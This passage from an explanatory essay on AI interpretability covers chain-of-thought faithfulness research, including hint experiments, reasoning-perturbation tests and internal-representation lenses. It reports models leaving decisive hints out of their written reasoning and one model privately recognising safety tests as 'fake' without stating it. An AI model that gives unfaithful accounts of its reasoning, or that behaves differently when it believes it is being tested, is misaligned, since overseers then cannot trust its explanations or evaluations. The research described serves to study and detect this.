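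Their disagreement resembles Shen's with Doshi-Velez and Kim over whether people can write down what they need from a model. If a safety problem can be turned into a task, researchers can compare methods on it, and the pragmatic approach has the advantage that its results can fail. But success on today's tasks is weaker evidence if nobody can anticipate the worrying failures. Supporters of the ambitious programme, however, have to show that complete understanding is attainable, and Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of it.

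By 2026, other groups wanted to study how mechanisms form during training, or to train models to report on themselves. Barez and colleagues do not rank these programmes. They say that much of the work assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. They also note that instructing a model in the prompt often controls its behaviour better than changing its internals.

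### Asking the model

An LLM can explain its own answers, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is easier to read than any attribution. MYCIN could translate a record of the rules it had run, but an LLM has no such record. It generates its reasoning the same way it generates any other text, after training that rewards plausible and helpful writing. The reasoning can therefore describe how a person would justify the answer instead of how the model reached it.

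Researchers have used two main methods to test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. One is to plant a cue in the prompt that shifts the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave plausible justifications for answers they had taken from superficial cues. The other method is to alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is wrong, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning.

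*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited paper from Anthropic, used the first method. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without artificial hints. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful on these questions, but not entirely.

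Written reasoning can still be useful despite these results. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 reply from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which says in its title that such reasoning "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". A model can use a hint without writing any steps, so it can easily leave the hint out. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the model has to do part of the computation in the text. Barez and colleagues cite evidence from 2026 that faithfulness may improve when a task requires reasoning.

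Gurnee and colleagues' experiments show that a model can do some calculations without writing them out. They told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, while the model wrote only the sentence. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had recognized the situation as a test, although it did not write this in its output. Suppressing these representations could make the model behave in harmful ways that it otherwise had not. This is a developer's account of its own models, and a list of words is open to interpretation, but the suppression experiments are stronger evidence than the words alone.

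Barez and colleagues recommend using interventions to check a model's explanation of its own output. If an LLM that assesses loan applications writes that it advised refusal because of six enquiries, the bank can change the number to three and run the model again. If the advice changes, the enquiries affected it, though other unstated reasons may have too. If the advice stays the same, either the enquiries had no effect or another reason was enough by itself, as with the applicant who had two defaults.
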